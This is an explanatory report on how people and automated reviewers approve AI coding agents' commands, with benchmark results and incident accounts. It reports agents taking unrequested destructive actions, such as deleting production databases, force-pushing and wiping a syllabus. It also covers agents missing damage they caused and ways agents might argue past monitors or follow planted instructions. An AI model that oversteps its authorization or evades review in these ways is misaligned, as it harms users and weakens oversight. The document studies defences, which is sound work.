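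One reading is that experienced users stop checking every command and watch for signs of trouble instead, although people who keep using a tool for 750 sessions probably trusted it more to begin with. Watching for trouble may be a better use of their attention, but they lose the chance to refuse a fast command, such as the PocketOS deletion, before it runs.

### Why people miss dangerous commands

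Anthropic describes approval fatigue as people answering so many prompts that they "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that reviewing every request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third of their survey respondents said they had become less careful over time.

But fatigue can't fully explain the experiment's results, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue might account for most of the later rise to 95%.

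Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, is one possible reason people miss errors in the commands they approve. A permission prompt encourages this bias by showing the agent's choice before the person has formed a view. If developers had to decide for themselves how to clear a cache, they might think of several methods and notice the risks of each, but when they see a finished command, they only have to decide whether it looks all right.

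People who approve commands one at a time can also lose situation awareness, which means noticing what is going on around you and understanding it well enough to act. A developer who has only approved the last 40 commands may not know which server the shell is connected to or which folder the agent copied ten minutes ago, though they probably would if they had typed the commands themselves. Without that knowledge, they can't judge a command like `terraform destroy`.

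The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that when designers automate the easy tasks, the difficult ones stay with the operators, who must also supervise the machine. They have to step in when something unusual happens, but they have had little recent practice and may not know what the system has been doing. A more reliable system can make this worse, because its operators see fewer failures and so get less practice catching them.

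These explanations call for different remedies. A break or fewer prompts might help a tired developer, but a rested one would still need to know what a script contains or which database a command will reach.

### Whether people should answer routine prompts at all

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing current agents makes people worse at it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Good oversight takes vigilance, critical judgment and skill at the underlying task. People keep these abilities through practice, and agents take over much of the work that provides it. Agents also produce more text and take more actions than anyone can follow. They ask the person who wants the job finished to decide whether each step is safe, which is an awkward combination of roles.

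Developers often use people's reactions to improve their AI models. If tired users approve confident plans that are easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as success, training could produce agents whose plans invite even less scrutiny, without anyone intending it.

The first part has better support than the second. Research on automation has documented overreliance and loss of situation awareness for decades, but some of the newer evidence comes from people writing essays or checking chatbot answers, which is quite different from approving commands. The training loop is a plausible prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential problem. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether people lose skills over months of using agents, because it followed each tester for only one session.

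People adapted to search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents are different. A search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize while the work is under way. Even so, the figures on experienced users suggest that people are already adapting to agents, mostly by approving fewer commands themselves.

Anthropic thinks an automated reviewer should take over most approval prompts. The case for this is fairly strong because the reviewer caught far more of the dangerous commands in the experiment than people did, and it doesn't get tired. It also leaves people more time for plans and results, where they seem to contribute more.

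Mitchell and colleagues recommend automating checks that don't need human judgment and limiting what an agent can do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its overseers notice, which is close to what Anthropic did with its testers. But they doubt that better tools will be enough unless overseers also get breaks, training and regular practice at doing the work unaided.

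It is harder to know how well people will handle the few prompts that remain. If the main constraint is limited attention, someone who sees five prompts a day should read each one more carefully than someone who sees 200. If careful reading depends more on following the work, the person with five prompts may do worse, because each one arrives without much context. The fall from 17% to 5% supports the first explanation, and the low starting point supports the second. The experiment doesn't show which is right, since none of the testers worked with only a handful of serious prompts. Wu and colleagues list the effect of the number of prompts among their questions for future studies.

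Reducing the number of prompts could also remove important ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approval policies, assuming that each prompt in a session makes a person more likely to approve the next one. Fewer prompts improved safety only when the remaining prompts covered the actions that mattered. The result depends on how quickly the simulated person tires, but the condition is sensible because a person who answers only five prompts can't catch a dangerous command that isn't among them, however closely they read.

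Some people read every prompt carefully, and Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. A developer who follows that advice after a month in auto mode may be seeing their first `terraform destroy` prompt in weeks, and will need time to check what the state file contains before answering.

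## Automated reviewers, and judging a command by its effects

In auto mode, an automated reviewer answers most of the prompts that would otherwise go to a person. How well it does this depends largely on the information it gets. The simplest reviewers apply rules to the text of a command. Others are language models that also read the user's request. A newer approach is to run the command in a disposable copy of the project and judge what changed.

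A reviewer's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. A stricter reviewer usually has fewer misses and more false blocks, so both rates are worth checking together.

### Rules that read the command

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe one of the more careful rule-based reviewers. CARE first unwraps the command, so that `bash -c "rm -rf build"` becomes `rm -rf build`. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1, for how risky this type of command is, how sensitive the paths are, whether it matches any of 139 known dangerous patterns, and whether its structure is suspicious. The total is a weighted sum:

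score = 0.3 × type + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. If the score is in between, CARE blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise passes it to a language model. The path score also depends on whether the command reads or writes. Printing a system file is usually fine, but adding a line to `/etc/profile`, which runs when people log in, is not.

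In a test on 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and blocked 0.9% of the harmless ones. It took about two milliseconds per command on average, because only 23 commands needed the language model. Without the model, CARE caught as many dangerous commands but blocked six harmless ones instead of three. Lowering the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 in that version raised the catch rate to 96.8%, but CARE blocked 23.1% of harmless commands.

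Even a low false-block rate can produce many false alarms, because dangerous commands are rare. Liu and colleagues consider a case where 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. CARE would stop about 76 of them, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless commands. If only 10 in 10,000 were dangerous, it would block about 12 harmless commands for every dangerous one it caught.

Most of the dangerous commands in the test came from collections of attack techniques, so the results are weaker evidence about accidents. CARE also never receives the user's request, so it can't check whether the user wanted a folder deleted.

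Rules are also weak because many different commands can do the same thing. A rule against `rm` doesn't stop `find -delete` or a Python script that calls `os.remove`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists filters that ignore a command's effects as a factor in 52 of its 290 reports.

### A model that reads the request

Claude Code's auto mode gives its reviewer the user's messages as well as the command. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan have started in this mode since version 2.1.283. If auto mode isn't available, the session starts in Manual mode.

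Deny rules and ask rules still come first, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains. Claude Code then sorts the remaining actions into three tiers:

- **Safe tools and allow rules.** Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions go ahead. So do actions that match the user's narrower allow rules. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to run any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
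- **File edits inside the project.** These go ahead without review, because the developer can inspect them later in version control.
- **Everything else.** The reviewer examines other shell commands, web requests, new subagents and changes to files outside the project.

Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", as in the incident from Anthropic's log, and the agent proposes to delete a dozen branches on the shared server. The reviewer model first makes a quick yes-or-no check, with instructions to block if in doubt. If that check flags the command, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Here it should block the command because the user didn't say which branches to delete, and deleting them from the server is hard to undo. It sends the agent this reason, and the agent can then look for a safer approach or ask the user.

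The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic hides the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by writing that the branches are its own. Hiding the output keeps out instructions that an attacker may have planted in a file. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. Hiding the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

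The drawback is that the reviewer can't always tell where the agent got its information. If an agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

A subagent gets its instructions from the main agent, but to a reviewer those instructions look like a request from the user. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check each task when the main agent hands it over. The reviewer also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, but can then only add a warning.

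After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If there is no one to ask, the session ends. This limits how long an agent can keep trying variations on an action the reviewer has blocked.

### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for an automated reviewer, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two sets of real actions inside the company. One set contained 10,000 ordinary tool calls, and the other contained 52 overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later.

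| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check cuts false blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls, but it misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR", and the agent wanted to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the shared server. The request was related to the action, but it didn't mention overwriting anything.

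A reviewer can often judge danger from the action itself, since a force-push can destroy work whoever asks for it, but consent depends on what the user meant, and people rarely spell out every step. If the reviewer required explicit permission for everything, it would block a lot of useful work. If it accepted any related request as permission, it would let through most overeager actions, because these are usually related to the task. An earlier approval doesn't prove consent either, since the user may have meant it to apply only once. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but didn't find a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

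Sometimes users consent to a command without knowing what it will do. Alexey Grigorev asked Claude to remove duplicate resources and then let `terraform destroy` run. An automated reviewer given only his request and the command might well have allowed it too. To detect the problem, it would also have needed the contents of the state file, which listed the production database.

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more of this kind of information. Before a command like `git reset --hard`, which discards unsaved changes, the reviewer now receives git's report of what has changed in the project. Claude Code also checks whether a push would go to a public or a private repository. Anthropic reports that such changes helped reduce the miss rate from 12% to 7% in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The tests didn't cover accidents,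 but a reviewer with information about what a command would discard should catch more of those too.

For a few actions, the user's consent makes no difference in auto mode. Anthropic designed the mode never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### How auto mode performs in use

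The miss rate depends heavily on which actions the reviewer has to judge. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers and 17% of the real overeager actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested it on tasks that deliberately left the target or the level of risk unclear, and found an overall miss rate of 81.0%. That figure includes file edits inside the project, which auto mode never sends to its reviewer. The results show that vague requests are a weak point, but they don't estimate the miss rate for ordinary work.

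Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other level of severity.

These percentages are hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flag each kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 24 with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the auto mode sessions and 381 of the manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two modes were equally safe. The real difference could also be larger than the published one. Counting serious harm per 10,000 sessions of each kind, flagged or not, would give a fairer comparison.

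*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews that Anthropic published, reports that about 10% of session transcripts on one team at the software company Gusto included a block. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. That may be right, but false blocks alone could produce a similar figure. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls and its errors are independent, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

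How these customers use auto mode may be more informative than the percentages. Two of them still rely on people for actions that are hard to undo or that affect others. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, turns auto mode off when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his own coding but switches it off when Claude reviews colleagues' code on his behalf.

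### Codex's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex also has an automated reviewer, but it examines far fewer actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer handles requests that would otherwise stop for a person, such as running a command outside the sandbox, editing files outside the allowed folders or making a blocked network connection. Anything the sandbox allows goes ahead without review. If an agent uses `rm` to delete source code inside the workspace, for example, Codex's reviewer doesn't examine the command, whereas Claude Code's normally does.

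Codex's reviewer has more information about the actions that do reach it. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their output. It can also run its own read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Like Claude Code's reviewer, it doesn't receive the agent's private reasoning.

If the reviewer refuses, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent has to find a substantially safer approach or stop and ask. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. The user can overrule a refusal with the `/approve` command, which allows one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

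Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report OpenAI's own results in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of internal sessions and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Its miss rate of 9.7% isn't comparable with auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic collected real ones. The remaining 0.9% of requests may not all have been false blocks, because OpenAI measured the reviewer against requests that users had approved, and users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

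OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox if too many routine requests reach the reviewer, for example by adding one neighboring folder that the agent needs. It advises against broad rules such as allowing every command that starts with `python`, because they leave the reviewer with little to review.

### The same command in two projects

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, published in October, give an example that neither rules nor a model reading the conversation can handle well. A user asks an agent to remove the build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What `make clean` does depends on the project's Makefile, which in simplified form might contain one of these:

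```
# Project A
clean:
	rm -rf src .git

# Project B
clean:
	rm -rf build
```

The command does what the user wanted in project B but deletes the source code and the whole git history in project A. The request and the command are identical in both projects, so a reviewer that sees only these must allow both or block both. It could ask to read the Makefile, but real build files often call other scripts or compiled programs, which are harder to check.

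Their system, CAPER, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. The agent works inside a Docker container with the network turned off. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container before each command.
2. It runs the command and records the files and connections that each process opens. It doesn't show the agent any output yet.
3. It compares the project before and after, and writes a short report. The report lists changed files, attempted connections, output and any passwords the command read. For small text files it includes the changed lines.
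4. A separate language model receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether the effects fit the task.
5. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the result and passes the output to the agent. The command doesn't have to run a second time. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In project A, the report would show that `src` and `.git` had disappeared. The model would have good reason to block the command, and CAPER would put both folders back.

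In one test case, this helped the agent finish the job. A user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, but the command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. CAPER's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and its reviewer blocked the command because of the apparent data loss. The agent then looked at the code, backed up the database and ran only the migration.

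### Keeping changes provisional

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* takes a related approach with YoloFS, a Linux file system that stores an agent's changes separately from the original files until a person accepts them. The agent works as though the changes were real. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. At the end, the person reviews the combined changes and keeps or discards them. YoloFS also prompts the person before the agent reads sensitive files, because reading can't be undone.

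Agents often don't notice the damage their commands cause, so it is useful to show them the effects. In the reports of file damage where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, for example, a code style checker deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11, without being told to look for it.

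In the other three cases, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to be part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent mentioned the deletion but treated it as normal. The person could still have rejected all three changes at the end.

YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed a person about 0.9 times per task without YoloFS and 0.4 times with it, and it succeeded about equally often either way.

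### Comparing the designs

Wu, Chen and colleagues compared CAPER with six other systems on two sets of tasks. The first set comes from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 716 small projects with source code, settings and git history. Each project gives the agent a reasonable request that could easily lead to harm. In some projects, an attacker has planted instructions. In others, the agent has to choose between a careful method and a risky shortcut, or notice a warning in the project's files. SABER uses fixed rules and a language model to score each run by the commands the agent ran and the changes it made.

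Hu and colleagues tested 13 models without a reviewer. Even the best, Claude Opus 4.6, caused harm in 54.7% of runs, leaving out those in which the agent couldn't do the task or refused needlessly. Harm was most common in the tasks with warnings in the files, at 82.5% of runs across the models, which suggests that a warning in a README file is a weak safeguard. These rates don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because the tasks were designed to go wrong.

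Wu, Chen and colleagues built the second set, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 of the YoloFS projects. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. The harmful code may be in a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task also has a "safe twin" with the same request, command and files, except that the tool does no damage. Blocking the tool in a safe twin therefore counts as a false block.

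The comparison used 682 of the SABER tasks and the same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, throughout. These are the main results:

| System | SABER tasks harmed | YoloFS-Ext tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | n/a |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
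| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code, because both used the same harness, agent and reviewing model. Replacing auto mode's reviewer with CAPER reduced harm by about a third on SABER and by almost nine-tenths on YoloFS-Ext. But the reviewing model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so auto mode may perform differently with one of Anthropic's models.

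Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 3.9% of the safe twins, so it didn't distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones. CAPER blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the harmless ones. The 1.0% includes only blocks of the command that ran the tool. CAPER blocked at least one command in 52.5% of all 204 tasks, so it must have blocked something in at least five of the safe twins.

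YoloFS did better than most systems on YoloFS-Ext, but this comparison leaves out the user's final review. Wu, Chen and colleagues scored the changes that YoloFS would have shown to the user, and some users would presumably have rejected the damaging ones. But the agent was a poor judge of its own work. It undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

CAPER's results also call for some caution. Its developers ran the tests, and each system attempted each task only once. They designed YoloFS-Ext around hidden changes to files, which a before-and-after comparison is well suited to catching. They also corrected SABER's scoring, which had counted some harmless actions as harmful, such as searching for the word "ssh". But CAPER had the lowest overall harm rate under the original scoring too, at 9.0%, compared with 16.0% for auto mode.

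CAPER's advantage on SABER was mostly in preventing information leaks and code tampering. On tasks that risked destroying data, harm occurred in 14.3% with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode. On tasks that risked destroying files, the rates were 10.6% with CAPER and 8.5% with CARE. Each category had fewer than 100 tasks, so these differences could easily be due to chance. It also makes sense that CAPER has less of an advantage on these tasks, because the deletion of files or tables is often visible in the command's text.

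### Predicting effects or observing them

Wu, Chen and colleagues used YoloFS-Ext to test whether it is enough for a model to predict a command's effects. The model read the command and the files it referred to, and the reviewer received its prediction in place of the report.

| What the reviewer received | Tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
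| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects reduced harm at least as well as running it did, but the reviewer still blocked most of the safe twins. A prediction can leave the reviewer unsure, especially with compiled programs, which the predicting model couldn't read. The reviewer blocked every safe twin that used a compiled program. Running the command and observing its effects was much more useful for showing that a harmless command was harmless. This may be its biggest advantage in ordinary work, where nearly all commands are harmless.

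More context didn't always help. When the reviewer received only the command and its observed effects, without the conversation, harm fell to 1.0% and it blocked none of the safe twins. Perhaps the reviewer had been using the conversation to excuse the damage. Anthropic's reviewer also did worse when it could read the agent's explanations. But a reviewer sometimes needs to see the request, since deleting a folder is only wrong if the user didn't ask for it.

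Running the command first took little more time or money than asking the same model without a report. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one, and the reviewer typically took another 3.2 seconds. The average cost of a SABER task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. The agent alone cost $0.006, so most of the expense came from the reviewing model. All the projects were small, though. In a larger one, a reviewer might block a build that has already run for an hour, and the developer would lose that hour.

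### What running the command first can't solve

CAPER's reviewer is still a language model and can misread a clear report or misjudge what the user wanted. Eight of the 102 dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm despite the report. A weaker reviewing model with the same kind of report blocked only 4.9% of the tasks' safe counterparts, but harm occurred in 33.3% of the dangerous tasks.

A single run also may not show what a program will do next time. CAPER keeps the result it has checked, so this isn't a problem for the command under review. But a cleanup script that works today could delete the wrong files tomorrow if a variable is empty or the date changes a folder name. The reviewer approves commands one at a time, so it could also miss damage that builds up over several harmless-looking steps.

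CAPER's most serious limit is that it can only restore files inside the container. It can't unsend an email or bring back a deleted cloud server or a row in a remote database, so the tests ran with the network off, which is much harder to do in everyday work. Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest sending network traffic to a stand-in that records each request and returns a dummy answer, so the reviewer can examine the request before anything leaves the container.

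That could have helped at PocketOS. A reviewer might have noticed that an agent working on staging was about to send Railway a deletion request using a token from an unrelated file. But the reviewer would have had to query Railway to learn that the volume held the production database and its backups, because a dummy answer couldn't have shown that.

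## What an unreviewed action costs, and when a check is worth it

CAPER can restore a deleted folder but not a deleted cloud server, so a person still has reason to review some commands before they run. Nobody has time to review them all, and most are harmless. To choose which to check, the reviewer needs a rough idea of how much harm a bad command would do and how likely the check is to catch it.

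### What a bad command costs

The most obvious harm is the direct loss, such as deleted records or a bill for servers that nobody needed. The disruption that follows is often worse. Deleting PocketOS's database took nine seconds, but the outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews (2026). During an outage like that, staff put off other work to make repairs.

An unreviewed action may also harm businesses other than the one running the agent. The car rental companies that used PocketOS depended on it for their reservations, and their losses would not appear in PocketOS's own accounts.

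Even when an unreviewed action does no damage, the owner loses the chance to choose a different one. Suppose an agent answers a complaint by offering the customer a full refund. The offer may be reasonable, but the owner can no longer phone the customer first or suggest a replacement. This loss is less obvious than damage, and it is hard to put a price on.

### The thirteen-hour outage at Amazon

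In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to GeekWire's summary, the report relied on four unnamed people, who said that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system in mid-December and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

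Amazon blames "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. By its account, the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. No customer contacted Amazon about it.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved. It called their involvement "a coincidence", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the change didn't require the usual approval from a second person. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have typed the same command,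 but an engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live environment to fix a fault.

The companies also disagree about a second outage. The Financial Times linked it to another Amazon coding tool, but Amazon says it happened outside AWS.

Losing a spending report in one region for thirteen hours is much less serious than losing storage or databases. Amazon still made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards, and says it did so to learn from the event, not because the impact was large. That is sensible, because the same permissions on a more important system could have done far more damage.

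### Whether anyone can undo it

The size of a loss depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action, which is hard to tell from the text of the command.

| Action | How it looks | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf node_modules` | A forced deletion of thousands of files | Downloading the project's libraries again, usually in a few minutes |
| `git reset --hard` | An everyday git command | Committed work is recoverable, but uncommitted edits are usually gone |
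| `prisma migrate diff` with a live database as the shadow database | A comparison | Restoring a backup, if there is one |
| Emailing the wrong price list to 4,000 customers | One short line | Nothing reliably brings the emails back |

A developer who reacts to alarming text will stop at the first row and may approve the third. Requests can mislead in the same way, because few people would think that renumbering pages needed a check. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also deleted a year of lecture notes.

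Reversibility is a matter of degree. A practical measure is the work needed to restore the earlier state plus the value of whatever can't be restored. If an agent deletes a build folder, that might be two minutes of compiling. If it deletes a database that was backed up at midnight, it is the time to load the backup plus the value of everything customers have entered since.

A mistake can also become harder to undo with time, because other people may act on it before anyone reverses the command. A shop can correct a wrong price in seconds, but by then 50 people may have ordered at that price.

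Backups make it harder to judge whether an action can be undone, because an untested backup may not work. Alexey Grigorev had automated backups of his course platform, but `terraform destroy` deleted those too. A developer relying on a backup should probably find out when somebody last restored it and whether the command could affect it.

### The deleted television season

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. According to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* ("TV4 postpones premiere"), Aftonbladet's sources said that the production company had given the agent access to the server and that many hundreds of days of work were gone. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown", so an AI agent may not have been involved.

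Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated the claim the next day, along with TV4's denial, and noted that no report explained what the agent was supposed to be doing on the server. By then, TV4 had investigated and found that human error was to blame and no AI was involved, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4's finding seems the better evidence, since the original story relies on unnamed sources and lacks basic details.

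The loss is much the same whoever deleted the edit. The backup failed, so the editors have to cut every episode again. The premiere was five weeks away, on 22 November, and has moved to 2027, according to Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*. The raw footage survived, so the season can still be made, but the delay is long and expensive.

### When a check pays for itself

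A check pays for itself on average when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that a command is harmful, d is the share of harmful commands that the check catches, L is the loss if a harmful command runs, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is $50,000 and one command in 10,000 is harmful. A review takes 20 seconds from someone whose time costs $90 an hour, so c is $0.50. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful commands, as Anthropic's testers did, each review saves

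0.0001 × 0.136 × $50,000 = $0.68

That is slightly more than the review costs. If the reviewer catches only 5%, as the testers did after 50 or more prompts, the saving falls to $0.25 and it loses money.

If all the risk lies in 1% of the commands, such as those that affect production, then one command in 100 within that group is harmful, and a review with the 13.6% catch rate saves $68. The table compares the options over 10,000 commands. The last row adds a slower check, in which the person spends ten minutes on each command and catches 80% of the harmful ones. The 80% figure is also invented.

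| What the person reviews | Cost of reviews | Average loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every command, catching 13.6% | $5,000 | $6,800 | $1,800 gain |
| Every command, catching 5% | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 loss |
| The risky 1%, catching 13.6% | $50 | $6,800 | $6,750 gain |
| The risky 1%, with a ten-minute check that catches 80% | $1,500 | $40,000 | $38,500 gain |

The catch rate in the first row is probably too high, because reviewing everything tends to lower it towards the rate in the second row. The last row costs 30 times as much as the third but does far better, because catching more of the risk matters more than speed once the risk is concentrated.

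Auto mode, an automated reviewer, caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, which with these numbers would save $4.45 per command. If an automated review costs a cent or two, it is worth running on almost every command. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in that experiment, the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so having a person read every command as well would save about $0.03 per review, less than the $0.50 it costs. On the risky 1% of commands, a person's review would still save almost $3, which is more than it costs.

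Checks have other costs too. A reviewer sometimes blocks a harmless command, and somebody then has to sort that out. An agent waiting for approval may also hold up other work. With these included, the average net saving per command is roughly

p × d × L − c − f × B − w

where f is the false-block rate, B is the cost of each false block, and w is the average cost of waiting. In the first example, the review came out $0.18 ahead. If the person also refuses 2% of harmless commands and each refusal wastes $10 of work, that costs $0.20 per command and wipes out the gain.

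Delay matters little when an agent is tidying a test folder, but it can matter a lot in an emergency. If an outage costs $200 a minute, waiting five minutes for a check costs $1,000. If the agent's action has a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, even a perfect check would save only $500 on average. But people and agents probably make more mistakes during an outage, when systems are in an unusual state. If the chance of harm rises to 5% and the check catches 80% of mistakes, the average saving is $2,000 and the wait is worthwhile.

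All of this supports selective review, provided that somebody can pick out the risky commands. A good first test is whether a command can be undone. A developer can't easily tell whether an agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 commands or once in 100,000, but usually knows whether a folder is disposable. The possible losses also range from a few dollars for a build folder to $50,000 or more for a production database. Sorting commands by possible loss (L) should therefore identify much of the risk, even when the probability of a serious mistake (p) is only a guess.

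A rule that selects commands for review based on what the person believes about the target will miss some mistakes. Grigorev knew that his course platform was valuable, but he thought the command would delete only duplicates. A rule that sends every `terraform destroy` to a slow check would have flagged his command regardless of what he believed.

### Why incident counts don't give a rate

The least certain number in the rule is p. In the first example, reviewing every command breaks even when about one in 13,600 is harmful. A developer who has watched 1,000 harmless commands still knows little about whether the true rate is above or below that. If the errors are independent, the rate could easily be as high as about 3 in 1,000. The developer would need to see roughly 41,000 commands without a serious error to be reasonably confident that reviews at this price weren't worth it.

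One of the largest recent collections of published incidents comes from Cyera, a company that sells tools for controlling AI agents and so has an interest in showing that the problem is serious. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 344 verified cases of harm to organizations between September 2023 and May 2026, including 188 with no outside attacker. In a separate post, Cyera says it started with 7,246 records from sources such as GitHub issues, news reports and developer threads. The post describes the 188 as cases that "hit production", which is different from having no outside attacker, since both accidents and attacks can affect either test or live systems.

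Even if every case is genuine, 188 is only a count, and it is consistent with very different accident rates. To calculate the rate, we would also need to know how many commands agents ran and what share of accidents became public. Suppose agents ran a billion commands in that period. If every accident became public, the rate would be about one in 5.3 million, and a review in the first example would save about a tenth of a cent. If only one accident in 1,000 became public, the rate would be about one in 5,300, and the same review would save $1.28.

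Counting the cases is also difficult. Anyone counting from early headlines would include the Swedish television series. Amazon's outages could count as two cases, one or none, depending on whose account is accepted. Amazon also had a separate group of outages in its retail business, and told Fortune (2026) that only one of them was related to AI.

Official databases have similar problems. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. One entry, *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), covers a vendor's survey in which 80% of companies using agents reported unexpected behavior. Another, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), covers a single deletion. Counting these as two incidents means very little.

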